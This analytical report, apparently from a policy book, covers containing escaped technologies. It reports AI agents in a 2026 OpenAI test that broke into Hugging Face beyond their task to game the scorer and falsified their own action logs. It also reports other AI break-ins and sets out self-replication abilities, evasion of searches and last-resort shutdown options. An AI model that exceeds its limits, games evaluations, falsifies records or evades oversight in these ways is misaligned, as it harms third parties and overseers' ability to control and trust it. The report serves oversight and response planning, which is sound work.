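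The J-value is probably most useful for finding extreme cases. Given these doubts, a J of 0.9 or 1.1 doesn't show whether a measure was proportionate, but anyone defending a measure with a J of 10 would need some other reason for it.

### Denmark's farmed mink

Denmark killed its farmed mink in November 2020 because officials feared a variant of the Covid-19 virus that had developed in the herds after people infected the mink. No technology had escaped, but ministers had to decide quickly on thin evidence, as responders to an escape do. An official commission later examined how they made the decision.

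Denmark was the world's largest producer of mink fur, with about 1,100 farms. The virus reached the first farm in June and had spread to more than 200 by early November, although by then the authorities were killing infected herds and healthy ones nearby. The WHO counted 214 people in Denmark who had caught mink-related strains since June. Twelve of them had a variant called Cluster 5, which had several changes in the spike protein, the part of the virus most vaccines target. In early laboratory tests on blood from a few recovered patients, antibodies blocked Cluster 5 less well than they blocked the ordinary virus.

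On 3 November 2020 the Statens Serum Institut, Denmark's infectious disease agency, warned that mink farming during the Covid-19 epidemic was a serious risk to public health and might undermine future vaccines. The next day the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that all the country's mink had to be killed. Farmers and officials killed about 15 million, although many early reports gave 17 million. They buried some in shallow trenches in Jutland, where gas from decomposition pushed carcasses to the surface. In 2021 workers dug up about four million and burned them.

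The cull clearly had a legitimate aim. It was also at least partly suitable, because it removed a large population of animals in which the virus could mutate, though it could not stop strains already spreading between people.

It is harder to judge whether the cull was necessary. Danish farmers kill most of their mink for fur every November and keep only breeding animals through the winter, so the real choice was whether to kill the breeding animals on healthy farms. The Netherlands had killed only infected herds and brought forward a ban on all mink farming. Denmark could have tried something similar, but killing the herds around infected farms had not stopped the spread, and officials would have had to test and guard the remaining animals for months.

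The government also had no legal authority for much of what it ordered. The law let it kill infected herds and those in a zone around them, but not healthy herds elsewhere. Police phoned farmers and read a script telling them they had to comply, and the government offered a bonus to those who finished quickly. Within a week it admitted the mistake, and Frederiksen apologised. The agriculture minister resigned on 18 November. In late December, when almost all the mink were dead, Parliament passed a law authorising the cull.

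The commission found in June 2022 that the order had been unlawful and that Frederiksen's statements at the press conference had been grossly misleading, but that she had not known this at the time. It criticised several senior officials more severely. Parliament formally reprimanded Frederiksen but did not put her on trial. The commission concentrated on how the decision was made and who knew about the law, so its findings do not settle whether the danger justified the cull.

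In January 2021 the main parties agreed on compensation, which they expected to cost between 16 and 19 billion kroner (about €2.1 to €2.5 billion). It covered the animals and the loss of the farms, but officials took years to value them all. A temporary ban on mink farming lasted until the end of 2022, and only a few farmers started again.

The variant soon looked much less threatening. On 19 November the health ministry announced that Cluster 5 had probably died out, since nobody had found it in samples taken after mid-September. Later variants such as Omicron evaded antibodies far more effectively, yet vaccines still prevented most severe illness. Poland and Finland kept farming mink, and no strain from their farms is known to have changed the course of the pandemic. Defenders of the cull reply that keeping millions of mink was dangerous because new variants might appear in them, so the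 disappearance of one variant proves little.

### What officials knew and what happened later

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. In experiments that the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people read about a surgeon's decision to operate and rated the same decision as worse when the patient died. But the outcome doesn't change whether the risk was worth taking when the decision was made.

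On 4 November 2020, Danish ministers had a warning from their own experts, the virus was spreading from farm to farm, and no vaccine had been proven to work. The first results from a large vaccine trial came five days later. The ministers should not be blamed for failing to foresee that vaccines would succeed or that the evidence on Cluster 5 would later look weak.

The legal problem is different, because officials in the responsible ministry already knew about it. Ministers can fairly say they lacked information only if they could not have obtained it in time, since judging people only by what they knew then would reward them for not asking.

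A rough calculation shows how likely ministers would have had to consider a vaccine-resistant epidemic to justify the cull. Suppose such an epidemic would have cost Denmark 2,000 billion kroner, a little less than its annual national income. The cull cost about 20 billion, so it was worth the money if it prevented at least a 1 per cent chance of the epidemic. But if killing only infected herds would have removed half the risk at little cost, killing the uninfected herds prevented only the other half, and the original risk would have had to be at least 2 per cent. Nobody published such an estimate before the announcement.

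Outcomes still matter for later decisions, because a measure that was reasonable on the first day can become unreasonable once people know more. Moving people away from Fukushima in March 2011 was much easier to justify than discouraging their return in 2015. Denmark had good reason to reconsider its ban on mink farming long before the end of 2022.

### A checklist

Officials can ask the same eight questions before they act and at every later review. A strong answer to one can often make up for a weak answer to another, so a very severe danger may justify a measure with a modest chance of success. But no danger, however severe, can make up for a lack of legal authority.

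1. Severity. How much harm would the escape do if nobody responded, and to whom? Days of life lost or money lost make it possible to compare the answer with risks that the government already accepts.
2. Probability. How likely is that harm, and what is the evidence? Officials should write down a range before they act, so that others can later judge the decision by it.
3. Reversibility. Could anyone undo the harm later, and at what cost? The same question applies to the measure, since a government can reopen a road but cannot bring back a herd.
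4. Chance of success. Can the measure reach enough of the escape to stop it? If an eradication campaign cannot find the last animals, for example, its benefits have to come from suppression.
5. Milder options. What would the best milder measure achieve? Comparing a drastic measure only with doing nothing makes it look better than it is.
6. Authority. Which law allows the measure, and does it cover everyone affected? Governments can check this in advance for emergencies they expect, including those that involve AI.
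7. Compensation. Who will lose money or property through no fault of their own, and how soon will they be paid? Prompt payment is fair, and it gives people a reason to report the next case, as it did for the farmer near Pirbright.
8. End date. When will the measure lapse unless someone renews it, and what finding would end it sooner? The people who renew it should have to answer the other seven questions again.

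## How companies, governments and the public responded to the AI escapes of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not realise this until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an AI model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a program with a known flaw. OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes, without some of the usual safeguards, and did not intend them to communicate with each other. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and an unreleased research model, which was trained to be very persistent and did most of the damage.

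### From the first note to the disclosure

The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August and its accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared software server |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet through that server; an OpenAI team notices at about this time |
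| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to ExploitGym, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken over the server, and start to rebuild it |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get onto the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | Another security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
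| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. One team had seen agents exchanging messages in May, but the managers who handled the July takeover did not know how significant this was. They blocked the route the agents had used, but the agents found another within three days.

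OpenAI traced the attack partly by luck. Its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled passwords from the same set because its attacker had stolen them, a detail Willison (2026) picks out as his favourite in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

By then the agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They had also gained administrator-level access to part of its network. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

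### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

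Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit did not give access to the flag. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents obtained the flags, so the attack could not have improved their results.

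The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked, all on a small scale.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the missed warnings or OpenAI's repairs. They relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting decisions.

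METR has since called for fuller investigations. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether the agents had learned to misbehave in particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months.

### Later disclosures

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. OpenAI had made its own disclosure nine days earlier, which may have prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

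More than three months passed between Anthropic's earliest case and the public announcement, compared with ten days for the attack on Hugging Face. Such delays can harm the victims, who cannot cancel stolen passwords or check their customers' data until they know about the intrusion. Hugging Face was unusual in that it detected the attack on its own.

OpenAI disclosed more incidents in September. Its agents had probed US government websites during the summer, and on 20 September an agent in a training run got around a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. The second case was minor, but it happened after OpenAI had spent two months tightening its networks.

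### What the companies stopped

OpenAI first acted against the agents' footholds in its own network. On 20 July its staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, closed the 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every use of the research model and its close relatives and locked away the files needed to run them, but on 29 July they found another version still in use.

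Agents could also use what earlier agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access with security keys from the earlier break-ins, which they had found in a shared store. The infected farm that officials missed near Pirbright in 2007 caused a similar problem.

OpenAI and Anthropic then paused parts of their wider work. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

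| Company | What it paused | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | The research model and models derived from it | No general restart; OpenAI reviews each use separately |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
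| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools | When OpenAI is confident in its new safeguards |

The August pauses were short compared with the seven months for which biologists halted some DNA experiments in 1974, and each applied only to the company that announced it. Six days after restarting its largest run, OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The September measure was broader and had no fixed end. Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests. That decision probably cost OpenAI more than the two-week pause, since it gave up a product it had been about to sell.

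OpenAI has also expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, aiming to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI claims that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but catching this attack is an easy test for monitors that OpenAI improved using what it learned from it. In June, an alert did reach the staff on duty, who traced it to the right test but let the test continue.

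In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. If the evaluators can report freely, the public will depend less on what each company chooses to disclose.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models. The main provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) are:

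- It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offers them to outside users and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.
- The company must be able to stop the system running, cut off its users and shut it down completely.
- The company must report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it.
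- After such an incident, the department may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company can ask the department to reconsider and can go to court, but asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order.
- Violations can cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order, and officials could check afterwards that it had done so. The government would not have its own switch.

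Congress was also considering related measures. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that Moran proposed a separate bill on incident reporting in late June, before the attack.

Lieu argues that the government already shuts down AI systems, but with the wrong tools. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant for trade, to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline because it considered their safeguards too weak. Officials had no defined threshold for acting and no milder measure available. His bill would provide a range of measures, such as slowing a system down or disabling one of its abilities. This range fits the necessity step of the proportionality test better than an improvised shutdown does.

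The draft AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, yet Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The article's stronger objections come from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. He doubts that officials could use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and he expects companies to do the minimum it requires instead of competing on safety.

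The July dates support Thierer's point about speed, since no official could have ordered a shutdown before OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. They also support the requirement that companies be able to shut their models down, because OpenAI needed several days to stop the research model everywhere and then found a version it had missed. It was still developing tools to halt tests across the company when it published its report in August.

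Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the "AI Kill Switch" bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The U.S. House lists the bill, H.R. 9917, as introduced. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether the bill covers an escape from a test

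The bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. It counts four kinds of event as a covered incident:

- interference with an instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

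This definition of "loss of control" is much broader than the strict one. The July agents falsified some of their records and pursued a goal OpenAI had not set, so their actions would probably have fit the third or fourth description even though the damage was limited. But all four kinds of event must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

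A government lawyer could point out that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of that environment. OpenAI could answer that ExploitGym was structured testing and that the agents were still trying to pass it. The bill does not define "other structured testing" or address what happens when a system leaves the test.

Some exclusion for testing is reasonable. Companies run tests to find out whether a model will hide its actions or resist a shutdown, and they might run fewer if every bad result led to a federal report. Congress could keep the exclusion but still cover escapes by ending it once a system enters computers that the tester has no permission to use.

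The bill's revenue threshold creates another gap. Its definitions focus on systems that a company offers to outside users, but the research model behind most of the attack was for internal use only. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, would fit the definitions more easily. A law that left out unreleased models would miss some of the systems most likely to escape, since companies test them before they finish adding safeguards.

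### Inquiries and voluntary agreements

On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI about the attack.

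On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It may still lead to useful audits, but a company under commercial pressure could abandon it without penalty. The Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would impose daily fines.

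The United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. An AI agent can enter a server in another country as easily as one at home, and officials there might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack by a foreign state. A quick message could correct the mistake, but only if the company responsible has already told the government sending it.

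### What the polls measured

Surveys from the summer of 2026 show that the public was already wary of AI, but they are poor evidence of how people reacted to the escapes. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had cooled after improving for two years, especially among young adults. Young adults' views worsened on measures including AI's overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs.

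Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) is based on an online survey of 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August. OpenAI's disclosure came in the middle of that period, so the overall results include people who answered before they could have heard about the attack. The researchers weighted the sample to match the population, but it was not random.

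The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a better baseline. Its survey of 1,320 adults used a panel recruited by random sampling and ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. If the centre repeats the questions, it can measure any change since then, but it will still have to separate the effect of the escapes from the effects of other developments in AI.

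The most quoted figures come from an exit poll at the midterm elections of 3 November, in which 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Pollsters asked about the two together, so the figures don't show how many voters had only one in mind. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports the same percentages as if they concerned data centres alone. In the same poll, 76 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

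Opposition to data centres crossed party lines. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans did not want one nearby, though they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026) thinks voters' anger over data centres helped them (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

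People can oppose data centres for reasons unrelated to the Hugging Face incident. A campaigner quoted by Nazzaro and Frazin mentioned lost jobs, rising energy prices and the political influence of technology companies. These objections are mostly about who AI harms, and better sandboxes would not answer them. The new governor of Texas has promised to halt the construction of data centres. That would meet some of her voters' objections but do little to prevent another escape, because the July agents ran on computers that already existed.

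### Failed tests or warnings

Some people see the July attack mainly as a badly run test. Thierer says the system did what it was directed to do and found security flaws along the way. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI had given persistent agents tasks they could not complete, removed safeguards and left them a shared server they could use to communicate. OpenAI could correct each of these conditions, and the known damage was limited.

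OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, considers it a major warning and thinks it might be the last. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, told Nextgov/FCW that it could be the first in a series of escalating accidents. On this view, the attack matters because of what the agents were able to do. Hundreds of them cooperated without permission, found flaws that the software's makers did not know about, and continued after some had recognised that they were exceeding their task.

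Both readings can be true, because an attack can result from a correctable mistake and still reveal a dangerous ability, but they differ on how much fixing the mistake would help. If bad test conditions were the main cause, repairing them should make escapes rare. OpenAI's rebuilt server held for less than three days, and another agent got past the company's network controls in September, which suggests that closing known routes is not enough. However, the September agent did far less, and two failures at one company are weak evidence of a trend.

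The limited damage is some comfort, but it depended partly on the fact that the agents were trying to get a better test score. Agents with the same access and a more harmful aim could have done much worse. The models also attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing.

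## Planning for an AI system that no one controls

Responders would find it much harder to stop an AI system that ran on machines its developer could not switch off. No AI system is publicly known to have survived that way, so plans for this are based on laboratory tests, role-play and comparisons with other escapes.

### What an AI system would need to survive

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. To persist outside its developer's control, a system would need a copy of those weights elsewhere and computers powerful enough to run them. It would need money to rent the computers, or stolen access to them. It would also have to start the copy without human help and keep it running when something broke. If people were removing copies, it would have to make new ones at least as fast, which means keeping its reproduction number, R, at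 1 or above.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that covers these abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups, and in nine of them on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent servers and copy weights out of poorly protected networks, but they struggled to pass cloud companies' identity checks and to set up copies that would last. In December 2025 AISI reported that two newer models had succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on its self-replication tests. It had not seen a model try to copy itself unprompted, and it thought that an attempt would probably fail outside the laboratory.

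These scores measure separate steps, while a real system would have to complete all of them. If four steps each have an 80 per cent chance of success and are independent, the chance of completing all four is about 41 per cent. Real companies also have staff who may notice a failed attempt. But the scores are from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. The agents of July 2026 gained administrator access inside another company, which is harder than copying files from a badly protected test network.

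Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that two openly available models had copied themselves, one in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. The researchers had told the models to do so and had given them suitable software and access to their own files. The copies ran on the same computer as the originals, so the experiment did not test whether a model could find a new computer, pay for it or keep it.

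### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework starts with the question of whether people could regain control. If they could not, a response plan would be useless, so he wants governments to remove the conditions that would make recovery impossible. For example, people should be able to shut down power stations by hand, and robots should stop working unless a system under human control regularly renews their permission.

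If regaining control would be extremely costly but possible, Gruetzemacher wants different responses to accidental and adversarial losses of control. For accidental ones, such as systems interacting too fast for people to follow, he wants automatic circuit-breakers that are easy to reset and that leave the systems disconnected if the breakers fail. If a system is working against people, more senior officials would decide on the harsher measures and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

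He groups the measures into three classes by how much they disrupt.

| Class | What responders disrupt | If accidental | If adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A single data centre at most | Automatic off-switches, human approval at set points | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Many data centres, networks or robots | Emergency shutdown orders, splitting up national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international action |
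| 2 | Power and other critical infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production despite catastrophic harm |

In Gruetzemacher's example of a Class 0 incident, an agent in a data centre attacks outside systems through unknown software flaws, and its developer stops it and makes later tests more secure. The example closely resembles what happened two months later.

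Automatic switches suit Class 0 much better than Class 2 because of false alarms. Suppose a switch checks for danger once a day and is wrong one time in 10,000. It will trigger by mistake about once every 27 years. If the real danger arises once in a thousand years, the switch will cause more than 36 mistaken shutdowns for every justified one. A data centre could tolerate those mistakes, but a country could not if each one cut off its electricity. Gruetzemacher therefore thinks circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, except perhaps with extreme thresholds.

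His broad category of accidental loss of control includes both sudden failures and cases where a society slowly becomes so dependent on AI that it can no longer manage without it. A circuit-breaker is a poor remedy for this dependence because it would cut people off from services they rely on.

He also suggests that officials move up a class once the incident has done about as much damage as the measures would. This gives them a definite threshold, but the damage they can still prevent matters more than the damage already done. If the damage doubles every day and has reached an eighth of the damage a shutdown would do, officials who follow the rule will wait three more days while it grows eightfold. If the damage has stopped growing, a shutdown may achieve nothing, even if the total is large.

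Gruetzemacher proposes restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" so that staff can check that the threat has gone before anyone lifts the restrictions. To be nearly certain, responders could replace the affected equipment or keep some restrictions indefinitely, though he doubts anyone would choose replacement except after an almost existential disaster. Checking prolongs the harm from the shutdown, so officials need to decide beforehand how much evidence of removal is enough.

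The framework leaves out detection and verification, and does not explain how responders would tell an accident from an adversary in the first hours. This is a serious gap because responders need to know which they face to choose between a quick reset and a prolonged containment effort.

### Three global measures of last resort

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people propose such "wild options" without asking how well they would work. He assumes that the AI has spread across the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. He thinks responders would do better to cut the power to the data centres running the AI if they knew which ones those were.

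The first option is to send another AI after the rogue system. Vermeer describes one kind that would copy itself onto as many computers as possible to use up the processing power the rogue system needs, and another, a "hunter/killer", that would find the rogue system and delete it. A hunter might have whole data centres to run on, while its target had only stolen computers. But a hunter under tight human control might be too restricted to win, and one without such control could become a second rogue AI. The worm Welchia caused similar trouble in 2003, when it disrupted networks while removing another worm. Vermeer considers counter-AI more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use counter-AI mainly to remove a system that responders had already contained, because it would not immediately cut off the computers and power that the system depends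 on.

The second option is to shut down the internet, to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that data takes. Many of them are outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act at once.
- The 12 organisations that run the top level of the internet's address book could switch it off. Nine are American, so this is more practical. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, and most lookups would continue for about a day. The address book also exists mainly for people's convenience, so a capable AI might manage without it.
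- Workers could disconnect the exchanges and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 existing or planned cables, and Vermeer thinks that disconnecting everything in time would be physically impossible. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

Any of these would harm banking, emergency services and the control of power and water systems. Responders would also lose their means of communication, as administrators did when they disconnected from the network during the Morris worm outbreak. Vermeer concludes that a complete shutdown is unlikely and that even a successful one would only contain the AI, leaving people to remove it without the internet.

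The third option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would explode nuclear weapons in space to create sudden high voltages in wires and electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. The effect is very uncertain because buildings weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce it about tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that this option is viable, even against a threat to humanity's survival.

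He concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention and plans agreed in advance more important. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on his work, so the two did not reach their views independently. The field is still small, and nobody can test its most drastic proposals.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how four groups handled an imaginary attack by AI agents. RAND ran the exercise over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 participants played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each session lasted two hours.

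In the first turn, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted vehicles, robots, power and water across the country. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, players learned that autonomous AI agents had caused the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they did not communicate with anyone.

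The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help quickly to secure networks and stop the spread, and they could hardly work closely with China while preparing to fight it.

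Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. Players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be infected, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted a private channel to China for such emergencies. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026 might eventually serve this purpose.

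In two sessions, players discussed how to keep the public from panicking and what to ask of civilians. Some thought civilians might destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared they would destroy equipment needed for the recovery. The research on earlier disasters suggests mass panic is unlikely, but confused instructions could still do harm. An appeal to smash robots would be especially hard to withdraw if the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

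An exercise like this can show what information decision-makers will ask for and which of their plans conflict, but not how likely the attack is or whether a response would work. In RAND's scenario the agents had already spread everywhere, so it is not surprising that many players, as Smith and colleagues report, thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The scenario also settled the question of blame after a week, which real investigators might not manage. Even OpenAI, which held the records, needed about that long to trace the July attack to its own agents.

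### The RAND and Apollo preparedness plans

A 2025 plan by Somani and colleagues at RAND is mainly about organisations: who watches for warning signs, whom they tell and who acts. It recommends better protection for model weights and a stronger safety culture among developers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, grades incidents by how severe and lasting they are, from a minor deviation to a bounded loss of control to a strict loss of control that people could not reverse. Its main advice is to limit where companies use an AI system, which tools it can access and what it is allowed to do. Companies can apply these limits today without knowing how to make a model trustworthy.

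The July attack suggests that both approaches are necessary. Apollo's would have led OpenAI to ask why supposedly separate agents could all write to one software server. RAND's would have required the team that saw agents exchanging messages in May to tell someone who could stop the test. RAND's plan is probably more useful once something has gone wrong, and Apollo's before then. Neither can reach a system already running on a stranger's computer, so they help least in the case Vermeer examined.

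Governments have begun to include AI in their general emergency planning. China's national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), but this does not mean that officials have a workable procedure. In the United States, RAND surveyed 24 experts in early 2025 for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. The experts expressed limited optimism about most of the legal and policy measures covered, and they became more sceptical over the survey's three rounds.

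### Applying the lessons of earlier escapes

How well responders could handle an escaped AI system would depend first on whether they could find it. Insect eradications were far more likely to succeed when searchers could find the insects easily. An advanced model is conspicuous in some ways because it uses a lot of computing power, which somebody has to pay for. But it may behave differently when it detects a search. Some of the July agents falsified records of their actions. Coypus also avoided traps, but an AI system might be able to read the responders' plans as well. Responders should therefore treat the number of copies they have found as a minimum. Repeated searches would also be less reassuring than they are for insects, because a system that evaded one search might evade the next in the same way.

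Responders would also have to act quickly, and how quickly depends on the doubling time.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system has ten copies running on outside computers, their number doubles every day, and a response team can remove 100 copies a day.

| | One-day delay | Eight-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Copies when removal starts | 20 | 2,560 |
| Copies added the next day if nobody acts | 20 | 2,560 |
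| Share the team can remove that day | All | About 4% |

A team that starts after one day can remove every copy that same day. A team that starts after eight days falls further behind each day, because it would have to remove more than half of all copies daily to make the number fall. If the number doubled once a week, there would be about 11 copies after one day and 22 after eight, and the longer delay would hardly matter. Nobody has measured a doubling time for an AI system in the wild, and growth would probably slow as suitable computers became harder to obtain. The example is therefore a reason to prepare to act within a day, but not to forecast thousands of copies.

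Responders would also need enough coverage to bring R below 1, which may be easier for AI than it was for worms. Code Red could run on hundreds of thousands of ordinary machines, while the largest models need many specialised chips, most of which are in data centres with known owners. A few cloud companies could together cover much of that capacity. But coverage would be harder for smaller models, which run on far more machines. And if one large provider or country refused to take part, the system could still have enough machines to keep spreading.

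An AI system is also easier to reach than a moth because it depends on hardware. Every copy needs a machine, electricity and usually a network connection, and a cloud company can disconnect a customer within minutes if it knows which customer is running the copy. On private computers, responders would face the same legal problem the FBI faced with botnets, and many owners would not clean their machines themselves, as happened with Conficker. Responders working internationally would also need permission from each country, or would have to act without it.

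Preventing re-entry is probably the hardest test to meet when eradicating an AI system. Once trappers had caught the last coypu in England, no more could arrive unless someone imported them. But people can restore an AI system exactly from one stored file, years after it stopped running. Its developer may keep the file for research, a thief may have a copy, and if the developer released the weights publicly, anyone can start it again. Even if every copy were gone, a similar training run might produce a similar system. Responders might well clear the system from one network, but they could rarely promise that it would not return.

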